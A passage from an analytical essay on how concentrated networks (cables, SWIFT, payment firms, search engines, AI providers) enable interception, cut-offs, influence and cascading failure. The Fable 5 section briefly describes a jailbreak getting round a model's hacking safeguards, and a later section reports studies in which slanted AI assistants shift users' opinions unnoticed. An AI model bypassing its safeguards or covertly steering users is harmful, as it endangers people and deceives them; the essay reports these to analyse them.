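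A provider that deletes a prompt immediately cannot hand it over if a warrant arrives the next day. Retaining prompts to catch misuse therefore also increases what governments and litigants can obtain. If the customer keeps the logs, a government has to get them from the customer or its cloud company instead.

### What a distributed network would still leak

In a full mesh no third party handles the messages, but in a network like Baran's grid every station that relays a message can read it. Suppose that an eavesdropper controls a fraction $f$ of the stations, and that a message passes through $h$ relays chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them belongs to the eavesdropper is

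$$1 - (1 - f)^h$$

If the eavesdropper has a tenth of the stations and a message takes five relays, the chance that the eavesdropper sees it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If two people exchange ten messages and each message takes a new random route, the eavesdropper has an over 99% chance of seeing at least one. Users are still much better off than with a hub that handles every message, but spreading out the relays doesn't make a conversation private. Strong encryption would hide the content from the relays, though most relays would still need the message's next destination.

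If the cables had formed a grid, Britain might therefore still have intercepted some of Zimmermann's telegrams, and their encryption would have been just as weak. But Britain would have had to tap many more cables to be confident of intercepting a particular telegram.

SHAMROCK depended more on there being few companies. The Army needed three companies to agree, and it persuaded ITT by pointing out that ITT would be alone if it refused. According to a 1946 Army letter, only two or three people knew of the operation at each company the letter discussed. With a hundred companies, some would probably have kept refusing, and the secret would have been much harder to keep for thirty years.

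If banks had sent payment instructions directly to one another, the Treasury would have had to collect them from thousands of institutions, many outside American jurisdiction, and could not have searched them all at once for a name. But each bank would still have kept records of its own payments, and an American bank would have had to hand them over if subpoenaed, including records of payments to and from foreign banks.

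An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are public. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer doesn't send prompts to an AI provider. But many people who use these models rent the computer from a cloud company, and then their prompts are on that company's machines.

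## Cutting users off

Cutting a user off from a hub begins with an order or a decision to do so. The hub then identifies the target among its users, the connection ends, and the target looks for a substitute.

An order to cut a target off may do it little harm. The hub's owner may refuse the order, as ITT at first refused to hand over telegrams. An owner who can't identify the target has to either leave it connected or cut off other people as well. And a target with a good substitute may barely notice the loss.

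### How much the target loses

Suppose that a hub is worth $a$ per month to a user, and that the best substitute is worth $b$ per month while the user is moving over to it. The move takes $T$ months and costs $S$, and afterwards the user is as well off as before. The loss from being cut off is then

$$L = (a - b)T + S$$

As an illustration, suppose the hub is worth 100 a month to each of two users, who differ only in how they prepared for being cut off. The unprepared user's substitute is worth only 40 a month at first, and moving takes six months and costs 50, so the loss is (100 − 40) × 6 + 50 = 410, or more than four months of the hub's value. The prepared user already has a tested account with a second provider. That substitute is worth 90 a month, and moving takes one month and costs 10, so the loss is (100 − 90) × 1 + 10 = 20.

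Preparing saves this user 390 if a cut happens, so if the chance of a cut is 5% a year, it is worth 19.5 a year on average. Users who would have to pay more than that for a backup may sensibly go without one, which leaves them exposed to a cut.

The size of the loss also limits what a hub's controller can get from a user by threatening to cut them off. The unprepared user would give up anything worth less than 410 to avoid being cut off, and the prepared user anything worth less than 20. The controller may therefore get a lot from the power to deny access without ever using it.

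Some cuts don't fit the formula neatly. If no substitute ever becomes as good as the hub, the user keeps losing $a - b$ every month. If the hub restores access before the user has finished moving, $T$ is the length of the cut, and the user saves the unspent part of $S$. The formula also leaves out the harm to the controller, who loses the target's business and may frighten other users away.

### Germany's cables

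Britain's Post Office and the Royal Navy had agreed to cut five major German cables in the English Channel, according to the Naval Submarine League. The agreement was part of Britain's pre-war planning for economic warfare. Britain entered the war at 11 p.m. on 4 August 1914, and within hours the cable ship *Alert* left Dover without a naval escort. Its crew dragged the seabed with grapples and cut four cables overnight, then struggled with the fifth as the weather worsened. According to Ashdown's *CS Alert* (2021), Germany had lost the telegraph cables connecting it to the United States by the end of 5 August.

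Britain had no legal power over the cables' owners, but to cut the cables it needed only a ship that could reach them and a navy strong enough to deter interference. Germany could have sent ships to cut British cables, but these made up so much of the world's network that a few cuts would have done far less damage.

During the Boer War of 1899–1902, Britain censored news from South Africa, which made German and French officials fear that Britain would use its cables against them too. The German Colonial Office then invested heavily in wireless, as *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* (2019) describes. Germany therefore had a substitute for the cables in 1914, a powerful transmitter at Nauen that could reach the United States and Germany's African colonies directly.

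After Britain cut Germany's undersea cables in 1914, Germany had to send messages by wireless, which anyone with a suitable receiver could pick up, or over other countries' cables, many of which ran through Britain. Room 40, the British navy's codebreaking unit, was able to read Zimmermann's telegram because it travelled over one of these cables. Exposing German messages to British codebreakers was probably part of the aim of cutting the cables. A state that controls several routes can close the one it can't read to push traffic onto the others.

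### Iranian and Russian banks

Every institution on SWIFT has its own code, which senders put on their messages. SWIFT can therefore exclude one bank without touching any other.

In March 2012, in response to Iran's nuclear programme, the EU prohibited SWIFT from serving Iranian banks under EU sanctions, and SWIFT disconnected them within days. SWIFT reconnected most of them in early 2016, after an international agreement to limit the programme took effect. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from that agreement and announced that American sanctions would return. Farrell and Newman point out that many of the penalties applied to foreign companies even if they had no presence in the United States. France's finance minister objected that America was not the "economic policeman of the planet", and the EU forbade European companies to comply with the sanctions.

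SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks in November 2018. It called the step regrettable and said it was protecting the stability of the wider financial system. America's allies hadn't agreed to the cut, though Farrell and Newman had thought their agreement would be necessary. The threat of American penalties was apparently enough. SWIFT was subject to Belgian and EU law, but the banks that owned it needed access to dollars.

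After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks by 12 March. It added three more in June, including Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The EU left Gazprombank connected because European countries were still buying Russian gas and needed a way to pay for it.

It is much less clear how much harm the exclusions did, because the trade figures don't isolate the effect of losing SWIFT. Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half between 2011 and 2013, but the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012, and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. Even if Iranian banks had kept access to SWIFT, a refinery buying Iranian oil might have found no bank willing to make the payment. Russia, by contrast, had a record trade surplus in 2022, mainly because energy prices rose and its imports fell.

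SWIFT only carries messages, so a bank cut off from it can still exchange instructions by telex, fax or telephone with any bank that is free to deal with it, though more slowly and with more mistakes. An asset freeze, by contrast, makes it illegal for others to deal with the bank at all. Losing SWIFT therefore has little further effect on a bank already under a freeze by all its important partners.

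A better test would compare payments at the excluded banks with payments at banks that faced otherwise similar sanctions but kept access to SWIFT. This comparison would still have two problems. Governments spared some banks because they handled energy payments, which would have held up better anyway. Customers of an excluded bank could also switch to a connected one, so the fall in payments at the excluded bank would be larger than the country's loss. A Russian exporter who could switch banks was closer to the prepared user with a loss of 20. Iranian exporters had fewer connected banks to switch to, and for some exporters the shortfall lasted for years.

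### WikiLeaks and the card companies

WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents, began releasing American diplomatic messages in late November 2010. In early December PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped processing donations to it.

No court had ordered the payment companies to cut off WikiLeaks, and none had convicted it of anything. American politicians had condemned the organisation and called on companies to stop serving it, but the payment companies justified the refusal by citing their own rules. The next month the US Treasury said it didn't have the evidence to impose sanctions on WikiLeaks, so private companies had already done much of what the government lacked the legal grounds to do.

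Most people who want to give money online have a card from Visa or Mastercard, so a handful of refusals cut off most donors. WikiLeaks said in October 2011 that it had lost 95% of its revenue, and it suspended publishing to raise money. The figure is WikiLeaks' own, and donations would probably have fallen somewhat anyway as the publicity of late 2010 faded. Bank transfers and the digital currency bitcoin still worked, but fewer people used them. In April 2013, more than two years after the cut, Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner to resume processing payments.

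### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people for war crimes and similar offences. President Trump imposed sanctions on it in February 2025, and Computer Weekly's *This rise of the splinternet?* reports that the Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was soon locked out of his Microsoft email. Microsoft has said it never suspended its services to the Court.

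Both versions can be true, because the prosecutor could lose his account while the Court kept its others. They differ over who was responsible and how far the episode shows that an American company will disconnect a foreign institution. Either way, the disconnection affected only one man, who could have worked around it fairly easily.

The larger effect was on people who hadn't been cut off. The Court decided to move to openDesk, a set of office programs from a German supplier, which meant paying to switch all its staff. Politicians elsewhere in Europe began to talk about an American "kill switch" and to press for European cloud services.

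### The order to cut off Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two AI models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in their own software.

Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models, told American officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". Anthropic left them running. At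 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. He also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that the order was the first export control to target specific AI models.

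Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, but complying selectively would have been risky for a company that faced prosecution if it let one foreigner through.

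Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other "countries of concern" might get hold of the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that one of the two legal provisions he relied on deals with users from a defined set of countries. But he applied the order to foreign nationals from every country, and Anthropic then had to cut off Americans too. As a result, what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people lost access. Anthropic was already blocking access from inside China, according to Tom's Hardware, so the order added least there, even though the stated danger was greatest.

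Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality to cut off access more selectively. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises businesses to consider checking the nationality of people who use AI through their systems, including those who reach a model indirectly through another program. These checks would make it easier to limit a future order to the people it targets, and would also give providers and their business customers more information about everyone else.

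### Was the order justified?

Officials gave several reasons besides the one in the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). Other officials complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic hadn't taken the problem seriously. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue, and Anthropic says the government approved the release beforehand. According to one single-source report, the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

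It is hard to tell which of these mattered most. Three days after the order, Hoefer (2026) warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that nearly everything known about it was second-hand, and that much of it came from people with an interest in the outcome.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and said that recalling models for such findings would stop the whole industry from releasing new ones. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that several weaker ones could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do this too, even its small Haiku 4.5.

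These were Anthropic's own tests, but some outsiders agreed. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

Sacks argued that any bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious. He had a point about the general risk, since Anthropic expected that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities) eventually. But Amazon's report was poor evidence that anyone had found one. If weaker models could already do everything the report described, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop an attacker.

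Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a transparent process set out in law. The legal basis for this order was doubtful. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software remotely in the cloud doesn't count as an export (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. Cutting off the models had taken less than five hours, and they had been off for 11 days when one of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June.

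The US government cut off access to AI models by stretching an existing agency's powers, though it may lack the institutions to cut other states off from the internet, as Farrell and Newman argued. It needed only Anthropic's compliance and could leave the question of whether the order was lawful until later.

### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic could enforce this rule because approved organisations are far easier to recognise than foreigners. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce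 Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks dangerous requests, and said it stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which made the restored product slightly less useful.

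Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before release. It would report serious jailbreaks to them quickly, assign staff and computing power to joint research, and help develop a common industry standard. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so it might have agreed to some of this without the order, but it was negotiating while the government was keeping Anthropic's two best models off the market.

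Most users of Fable 5 probably lost little, because the cut lasted about 18 days (0.6 months) and Anthropic's previous best public model, Opus 4.8, remained available. Someone who valued Fable 5 at 100 a month and Opus 4.8 at 90 would have lost (100 − 90) × 0.6 = 6, plus the trouble of switching. Businesses whose software called Fable 5 automatically could face an interruption until they switched it to another model. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend their networks had a less similar substitute, and Axios reports that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

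The government could not have done the same to an open-weight model because, as Reddie points out, nobody can practically contain a model's distribution after its release. It could have ordered a company to stop hosting the model, but people who already had a copy could have kept running it.

The order also affected companies it didn't name. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners at the administration's request. Right after the cut, someone familiar with the events had told Axios that it created a "de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now want to defy the White House.

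## Setting the terms of use and shaping what users see

Users who would lose a lot if they were cut off from a hub will often accept its controller's conditions, such as a higher fee or a ban on certain uses. Outsiders then see only a customer who agreed to a contract. The controller's influence can be even harder to notice when it chooses what users see, because people can't object to missing something they have never heard of.

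### The "money trust"

In the early twentieth century, American railroads raised money mainly by selling bonds. An investment bank underwrote each issue, meaning it bought the bonds or guaranteed their sale, and then distributed them to investors. *Did J. P. Morgan's Men Add Value?* (DeLong, 1991) reports that in the years before the First World War, issues worth more than $10 million always passed through one of six banks. The largest of the six was J. P. Morgan & Co.

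In 1912 a House committee chaired by Arsène Pujo, a congressman from Louisiana, began to investigate whether a "money trust" controlled American credit. Its *Report of the Committee Appointed Pursuant to House Resolutions 429 and 504* (1913) counted the seats on company boards held by partners and directors of five institutions: J. P. Morgan & Co., the First National Bank, the National City Bank and two trust companies that Morgan controlled.

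| Kind of company | Companies | Directorships | Resources or capitalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and trust companies | 34 | 118 | $2.679 billion |
| Insurance | 10 | 30 | $2.293 billion |
| Transport | 32 | 105 | $11.784 billion |
| Production and trade | 24 | 63 | $3.339 billion |
| Public utilities | 12 | 25 | $2.150 billion |
| Total | 112 | 341 | $22.245 billion |

The bankers couldn't lend most of the $22.245 billion total, because it included railroad tracks and factories, and more than half of it was the capitalisation of transport companies. They also held only about three directorships per company, a minority on a large board. But they controlled some companies much more firmly through voting trusts, in which shareholders hand their votes to a few trustees. Three trustees, two of them Morgan partners, chose the whole board of the Guaranty Trust Company, the largest trust company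 in the country.

The committee explained the bankers' control of credit more by a circular flow of money than by the number of board seats they held. Bankers on a railroad's board could influence where the railroad deposited its cash. The deposits went to banks and trust companies that the same bankers controlled, which then helped buy the next bond issue. A rival underwriter would have had trouble finding large buyers outside this circle.

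The leading banks also didn't compete for each other's customers. They usually bought bond issues jointly, and once a group of banks had handled one issue for a company, it expected to handle the next. Bankers told the committee that this was a matter of professional ethics. George Baker, chairman of the First National Bank, was asked whether his bank had competed with Morgan for any securities in the past five years, and said he didn't know that it had.

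Smaller banks went along because they wanted a share of the business. They earned easy commissions by helping to guarantee an issue, and many joined even when they doubted its merits, for fear of not being invited again. For a planned $170 million issue of New York subway bonds, Morgan and its two main allies were to receive 3%, or $5.1 million, for forming the group of underwriters. The 100 to 125 underwriters would bear the risk that the bonds didn't sell.

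J. P. Morgan testified that he had no power over any industry, and that lenders cared more about a borrower's character than about his property. Yet in 1910 he had paid about $3 million for a majority of the shares in the insurer Equitable Life, although they paid him less than $4,000 a year in dividends. When the committee asked why, he said he had thought "it was the thing to do". The committee suspected that he wanted control of Equitable's $504 million in assets, which included shares in several banks and trust companies. This is an inference, but it explains the price much better than the dividends do.

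The committee couldn't show that the bankers had a definite agreement to control credit. It had no evidence from impartial sources that they had abused their position, except possibly by charging too much. It couldn't see the national banks' books, because the banks refused to open them and the President declined to have an official obtain the information. It found no proof of an agreement on the daily interest rate for stock exchange loans, but warned that the bankers' power "could be exercised without leaving proof or trace behind". That may well have been true, but it made the charge almost impossible to disprove.

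### What bankers did for the companies

DeLong estimates that having a Morgan partner on the board added about 30% to the value of a company's ordinary shares in 1910–12, mostly because these companies performed better than others in similar positions. He argues that investors knew little about the companies they put money into. A Morgan partner could watch the managers and replace bad ones, and the bank had too much future business at stake to deceive investors. On this view, Morgan was trustworthy partly because banking was concentrated.

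Customers may have paid for some of the 30%. The same bankers sat on the boards of competing companies, which made it easier for those companies to keep prices up. Baker, for instance, was a director of six railroads that together carried 80% of Pennsylvania's anthracite coal. Hannah (2007), in *What did Morgan's Men really do?*, is more sceptical and attributes Morgan's high profits partly to deals involving conflicts of interest that were already illegal in London.

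Comparing companies with and without a Morgan partner also cannot rule out that the partners picked companies that would have done well anyway. Frydman and Hilt (2016), in *Investment Banks as Corporate Monitors in the Early 20th Century United States*, addressed this problem using a change in the law. Section 10 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibited bankers from sitting on the boards of railroads whose securities they underwrote. Congress kept postponing the rule, which took effect only in 1921, after President Wilson vetoed another delay.

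Frydman and Hilt measured how much of each railroad's underwriting had come from banks on its board up to 1913, before anyone could react to the new law. They then compared how railroads with strong and weak ties fared after 1921. Investment at the railroads with strong ties fell by 28% of the 1920 average. Their valuations and borrowing also fell and their interest costs rose, by 2% to 5% of the 1920 averages. Industrial companies and utilities, which the rule didn't cover, showed no such effects.

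The results count against a popular criticism of the bankers. In *Other People's Money*, the lawyer Louis Brandeis used the committee's figures and argued that bankers on boards made railroads borrow for bad acquisitions and sell their bonds too cheaply. If he was right, the railroads' interest costs should have fallen when the bankers left. The results give more support to his criticism of other conflicts of interest, since railroads that had shared directors with their equipment suppliers gained somewhat in value after 1921.

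The bankers could have helped the railroads and still had power over them. Frydman and Hilt think the rule hurt railroads by cutting the banks off from information. But a company that can raise money only through a few banks may also suffer when its ties to them weaken, and the railroads tied to the highest-ranked banks suffered most. A study of established railroads also can't measure the harm to companies that never started because no large bank would back them. Brandeis told a Morgan partner that people feared the firm, and that its influence tended "toward paralysis rather than expansion".

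During the committee's hearings, Morgan's partners tried to improve their reputation by planting articles in prominent newspapers. Frydman and Hilt found in one partner's papers that they also opened negotiations to buy newspapers, including the *Washington Post*. Banks had to make deliberate efforts like these to influence the news, whereas Western Union had carried most of the country's news since the 1860s. By 1913, the money trust's banks had seven representatives on Western Union's board.

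### Western Union, the Associated Press and 1876

American newspapers got much of their news from distant cities through the Associated Press (AP), an alliance of regional news agencies. After Western Union won its near monopoly in 1866, it signed contracts with AP that gave the alliance low rates for its dispatches. In return, AP agreed to send them over Western Union's wires and not to support competing telegraph companies. Newspapers outside AP had to pay much more for telegraphed news, so Western Union's terms helped determine which newspapers could compete.

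AP's editors chose which dispatches to send, and in the 1876 presidential election some of them favoured the Republican candidate, Rutherford Hayes. William Henry Smith, who ran the western branch of AP, was a close friend of Hayes and had promoted him for the nomination. Democrats complained that AP's reports were slanted and called it the "Hayesociated Press".

The Democrat, Samuel Tilden, won the popular vote by fewer than 250,000 votes. The presidency depended on the electoral votes of a few states where both parties claimed victory, and Hayes eventually won by a single electoral vote. It therefore mattered that Republicans hadn't conceded on the morning after the election, when most newspapers thought Tilden had won.

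One explanation, which History News Network credits to a book by the legal scholar Tim Wu, is that Western Union leaked a customer's telegram to the *New York Times*, a Republican paper. The company kept a copy of every telegram, and this one showed that Democrats weren't sure they had won. The *Times* told the Republicans, who decided to fight on.

HarpWeek gives a simpler account. Two Democratic party chairmen telegraphed the *Times* themselves to demand its count of Tilden's electoral votes, and the editor, John Reid, deduced that they were unsure of the result. He could therefore have learned of their doubts without a leak. The paper's early edition called the result uncertain, and at six in the morning Reid went to Republican headquarters to rally the party's leaders.

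Republicans then sent telegrams urging their colleagues in the disputed states not to concede. The Reconstruction Era's *Counting the Vote in 1876* describes how Reid took the telegrams to a Western Union office and charged them to the newspaper's account. The telegraph helped the Republicans organise quickly, but any paying customer could have used it in the same way.

The evidence of a leak after the election is better. American Heritage recounts that copies of Democratic telegrams from Western Union's files reached the press and revealed that Democrats had tried to bribe the boards that certified the votes. However, Congress had already obtained telegrams from the company by subpoena, so the leak doesn't prove that Western Union chose to expose the Democrats.

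The contracts with AP and Smith's friendship with Hayes are well documented. The evidence that Western Union disclosed a decisive telegram on election night is much weaker, and nobody can say how many votes AP's reporting changed. Readers in 1876 couldn't easily check for slant, because a town's newspapers often printed the same AP dispatches. Common-carrier duties, which oblige a network to serve all customers on equal terms, would have limited the favours Western Union could do for AP, but not AP's editors' choice of stories.

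### Search rankings

A search engine has to rank its results, and most people look mainly at the first few. In *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) and Its Possible Impact on the Outcomes of Elections* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested whether the order alone can change how people vote. They ran five randomised experiments with a total of 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India.

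Participants read short descriptions of two candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then researched the candidates for up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine. Everyone could reach the same 30 web pages, but one group saw the pages favouring the first candidate at the top, another saw those favouring the second, and a control group saw a mixture. Afterwards, all participants said again whom they would vote for.

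Epstein and Robertson called their measure "vote manipulation power". If $p$ people in the two biased groups supported the candidate whom their rankings favoured before searching, and $p'$ did so afterwards, it is

$$\text{VMP} = \frac{p' - p}{p}$$

In the largest American experiment, with 2,100 people, support for the favoured candidate rose by 37.1%, which would take it from 50 people in 100 to about 69. In another version, the researchers placed one page favouring the other candidate near the top of the list. None of the participants seemed to notice the bias, and support for the favoured candidate still rose by more than a third.

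The American participants were judging two candidates from an Australian election, and most knew almost nothing about either. The Indian experiment was closer to real life because its 2,150 participants were about to vote in their own country's 2014 election. The effect there was 10.6%. Strong prior information evidently protects people to some extent, though 10.6% is still a lot in a close race.

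Suppose a tenth of a country's voters are undecided and evenly split, and all of them use the same biased search engine. An effect of 10.6% would move about 0.5% of the electorate from one candidate to the other and change the margin by about 1.1 percentage points. The American figure would change it by 3.7 points. Both estimates hold only if the effect lasts until the vote, but the experiments measured opinions immediately after one search. Real voters also talk to friends and see the other side's advertising.

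Epstein and Robertson built the biased rankings themselves, so their experiments show that a search company could influence some voters without most of them noticing, but not that any company has done so. A campaign can also try to push its pages up the rankings. Its opponents can do the same in response, but they can't counter a bias that the search company builds into the ranking.

### When the hub writes the answer

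Users of a biased search engine can scroll down to find opposing views, but an AI assistant usually gives them a single answer in its own words, without listing the pages it might have used instead. The provider can influence that answer through the model's training or through hidden instructions that accompany every prompt. Either method can bias which facts the assistant mentions, how confidently it states them and what it says when the user objects.

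In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk to an assistant that was liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task the participants gave their opinions on little-known political topics, and in the other they divided a city's spare money between services such as education and public safety. People who talked to a slanted assistant moved towards its position, even when that position went against their own party's. Those who knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

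An AI writing assistant may change users' views without arguing with them. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write about subjects such as the death penalty while a biased assistant suggested how to finish their sentences. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, people's views moved towards those in the suggestions. Most didn't notice the bias or its effect on them, and warning them about the bias before or after the task didn't reduce the shift. People who saw similar suggestions as a plain list of text shifted less, so writing with the assistant seems to add to the effect of reading its arguments.

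Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to move. Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), had AI models openly argue for a candidate in real elections. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale of support. That is more than a typical political advertisement achieves, but a shift of that size rarely changes a vote. The effects on opposition voters in Canada and Poland were larger, at around 10 points. The participants had all agreed to a political conversation, which most users of an assistant never start.

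These experiments are good evidence that a slanted assistant can shift opinions, at least briefly. Like the search experiments, they don't show that commercial assistants are slanted on purpose. A company's choices can also affect users' opinions unintentionally, because any answer on a controversial subject includes some points and leaves out others. Western Union could have carried every newspaper's dispatches on the same terms. The closest equivalent for an AI provider is to have its model treat different views fairly, but people disagree about what that requires.

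Slant is also harder to detect in an assistant than in a ranking. A researcher can send the same search to several engines and compare the lists. An assistant's answers depend on the wording of the question and on the rest of the conversation, so the researcher has to collect many conversations and judge the text of each. If the market had several independent assistants, users could compare their answers, but assistants that all use one company's model would probably share its slant.

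### Anthropic and the Defense Department

AI providers also set conditions on what customers may do with their models. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. In later negotiations, the company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States, while the department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

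The negotiations failed, and in February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The government designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two legal provisions. The Defense Department began to remove Claude from its systems and prohibited contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. It argued that the government was violating its right to free speech by punishing it for its opinions, and had misused a national security law to avoid the normal process for cancelling a contract. The department argued that it couldn't depend on a model whose supplier might block a task the department considered lawful and necessary.

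In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled one designation of Anthropic unlawful. She concluded that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, and had no real basis to believe it would sabotage its models. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her decision.

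On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security tasks. He noted that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into the model. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority didn't doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also said that it did not disagree with the San Francisco court's conclusions.

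Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law doesn't treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as the kind of risk that justifies a blacklisting. If it did, a supplier that openly refuses to sell something for a certain purpose could face the same label as one that hides a flaw in its product.

The department had a reasonable worry about dependence, which was enough to make it want a different supplier even if it didn't suspect sabotage. A customer can break a condition that exists only in a contract and argue about it later in court. But a condition built into a model takes effect at once, possibly in the middle of an operation, and a supplier that controls updates can add new conditions.

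That is a good reason to stop buying Claude, but a weaker one for restricting other companies' use of it. An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can only take its business elsewhere. The Defense Department is the main customer of many contractors, so it could also make them choose between Claude and their military work. Anthropic could set conditions because the department wanted its model, and the department responded by using its position as a hub for military spending.

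The appeals court delayed the effect of its decision, and Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. Lin's ruling against the other designation remained in force. Even if the September ruling takes effect, it covers only work for the Defense Department, and other federal agencies can still use Claude.

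## Failures that spread because many depend on one system

All of a hub's users can lose service at once without anyone intending harm, for example because of a small mistake in a program. How far the damage spreads depends on how the network is connected, what its parts have in common and how much spare capacity they have.

### Random faults in a network with hubs

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, all the nodes had roughly the same number of links. The other had grown by preferential attachment, so it had a few hubs and many nodes with few links. The researchers removed nodes and measured the average length of the shortest routes between those that remained.

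Removing 5% of the nodes at random from the network with hubs didn't lengthen the average route, because most of the removed nodes had few links and hardly any routes ran through them. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled the average route's length, and removing about 18% in this way broke the network into small pieces. In the network without hubs, the method of choosing nodes made little difference. Routes grew steadily longer either way, and the network broke up when about 28% of the nodes were gone.

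The same pattern appeared in a map of the internet of the time, which had 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random did not change the average route length, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it.

The simulation removed the best-connected nodes to imitate an attack, but accidents can also hit hubs. If 10,000 nodes are equally likely to fail and ten of them are major hubs, on average only one fault in 1,000 will hit a major hub. If ten users are connected only through a single hub, and all 11 nodes are equally likely to fail, one fault in 11 will hit the hub and disconnect everyone. The simulation also made failures less harmful than they are in reality, because it assumed that a failed node never damaged its neighbours and that the surviving nodes could carry any amount of extra traffic.

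### One provider or ten

Suppose that all of a country's hospitals use one computing provider, which has a 1% chance of failing in any year. Every hospital then stops in 1% of years. If the hospitals are instead split equally between ten providers, each with its own independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one provider fails in a given year is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

The chance that all ten fail in the same year is $0.01^{10}$, which is practically zero. The expected loss is the same in both cases, since on average 1% of hospitals lose their provider each year.

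Whether a single provider is worse than ten separate ones depends on how quickly the harm grows with the number of hospitals that stop. If losing a tenth of them does 1 unit of harm and losing all of them does 10, both arrangements cause an average of 0.1 units a year. But losing all of them can do more than ten times the harm of losing a tenth, because ambulances then have no working hospital to take patients to. If a total failure does 100 units of harm, the single provider causes an average of 1 unit a year, while the ten providers still cause 0.1. Concentration therefore matters most where one total failure is far worse than ten partial ones combined.

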